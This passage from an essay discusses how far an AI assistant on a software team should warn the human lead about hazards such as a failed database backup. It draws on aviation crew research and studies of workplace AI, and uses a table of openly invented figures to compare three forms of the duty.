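When a captain explains why a first officer's concern is mistaken, the time is well spent, because the first officer will know better next month and in ten years may be a captain hearing such concerns herself. Shively and colleagues point out that a first officer may be a rookie or may have more flight experience than the captain, and that a good captain adjusts. Close supervision that helps a rookie would seem condescending to a veteran.

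An assistant may raise the same mistaken objection next month because it has no record of the last conversation. One interviewee at Microsoft complained that an AI tool lost track of the original patterns as the work went on. A developer can also replace the model overnight, and the new version may be better or worse at reading logs, so the lead's experience with the old one is only a rough guide. Schmutz and colleagues report that trust in human teammates tends to build over time, whereas trust in AI tends to fall because people expect too much of it at first.

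A working agreement can do some of what a junior's memory does. If the lead explains that the test database's backup always fails and that this doesn't matter, Sam can add it to the agreement, and the assistant will have the exception next time, even if a different version is running.

Human juniors may also lose chances to learn. One interviewee described tasks that used to go to interns or junior developers to build their skills, but that an AI now finishes quickly. Checking a backup and telling the lead that it failed is a good first task of this kind. If the assistant gives all such warnings, juniors get no practice in challenging a superior, and the team will want them to have that skill when the assistant is wrong.

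### What the lead needs from any warning

Many of the human practices still apply, because the same person hears the warning. A new backup takes three hours whoever reports the failure, so the lead needs an early, specific warning that she can check.

In a study by Choudhuri and colleagues, Microsoft employees rated several qualities as more important in an AI than in a human colleague. One group had four qualities: being available, knowing the subject, not agreeing by reflex and directing people to the right expertise. On a five-point scale of importance, these averaged 4.35 among employees who rated an AI and 3.98 among a separate group who rated a human colleague. Employees also wanted seven of the 11 qualities that concerned transparency and principle, such as signalling uncertainty, more strongly from an AI. One interviewee wanted an AI to ask "are you sure" before deleting a code repository,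 but also to carry out instructions it had no reason to refuse.

A good challenge also leaves room for a better idea. Shively and colleagues want automation to evaluate options that the human proposes, compare them with its own and give its reasons. Suppose the lead responds to the warning by suggesting a quick copy of the orders table alone. The assistant should be able to reply that this would take 20 minutes and protect the orders, but not the customers' addresses. That would help the lead more than a junior colleague repeating "I'm uncomfortable".

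### Three forms of the duty

A team could expect an AI assistant, like a junior colleague, to speak up about anything that worries it, including a plan that seems rushed or a lead who sounds exhausted. Human colleagues sometimes prevent an accident by voicing a vague unease.

Alternatively, the team could expect the assistant to speak up only in the cases agreed in advance. This fits Shneiderman's view, since people decide when the machine speaks and answer for that decision. It is also predictable, but it leaves the assistant silent about hazards that nobody thought of, and a team that never writes an agreement gets no warnings at all.

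A narrower duty between these is to tell the person responsible about serious hazards that somebody can check. A hazard is serious if the team couldn't undo the damage or if it would harm people outside the team. The failed backup qualifies even if nobody thought to list backups.

The choice depends partly on how good the assistant's hunches are. Suppose a team faces 20 serious hazards in a year. Twelve are of kinds the team has listed in an agreement, five more would show up in logs or messages, and three can only be guessed from hints. The assistant spots all 20. Its checkable warnings are right about 85 per cent of the time, but only one in twenty of its hunches is right. Suppose also that people act on warnings as often as past warnings have proved correct.

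| Duty | Warnings | Correct | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the team has agreed | 14 | 12 | About 10 |
| Serious and checkable hazards | 20 | 17 | About 14 |
| Same as a colleague's | 80 | 20 | 5 |

With these invented figures, the assistant has to raise 60 hunches to catch the last three hazards, and by then the team has stopped paying attention to the other 17. If about two hunches in five were right, the broader duty would do slightly better than the narrower one. An experienced colleague may well reach that level, because she can hear the lead's voice and has watched the lead run other migrations. So it can make sense to ask Sam for hunches but not the assistant, and to change this if the assistant's record improves. The team could also have the assistant label its hunches, to keep them from discrediting its other warnings.

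The narrower duty seems the best of the three for now. It covers hazards that an agreement omits, and it requires the kind of warning that loses the least value when the speaker has no stake and limited context. It is weakest when a hazard is serious but hard to check. The assistant can then ask someone who knows the answer, for example, "Is anyone using the old database tonight?"

The duty is a minimum, and a team can invite the assistant to offer more.

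People are still accountable for each part. The developer is accountable if the model can't recognise a failed backup in a log it is supposed to read. One engineer should own the assistant's settings and tests, and is accountable if nobody gave the assistant access to the log. Sam is still accountable for the backup, and the lead for going ahead after a clear warning.

Developers could make the narrower duty the default, because a team that has just added an assistant to its chat won't yet have written a working agreement. The team could still set the assistant to answer only direct questions. Whoever changes that setting should tell everyone else in the chat, since they may be counting on warnings the assistant will no longer give.
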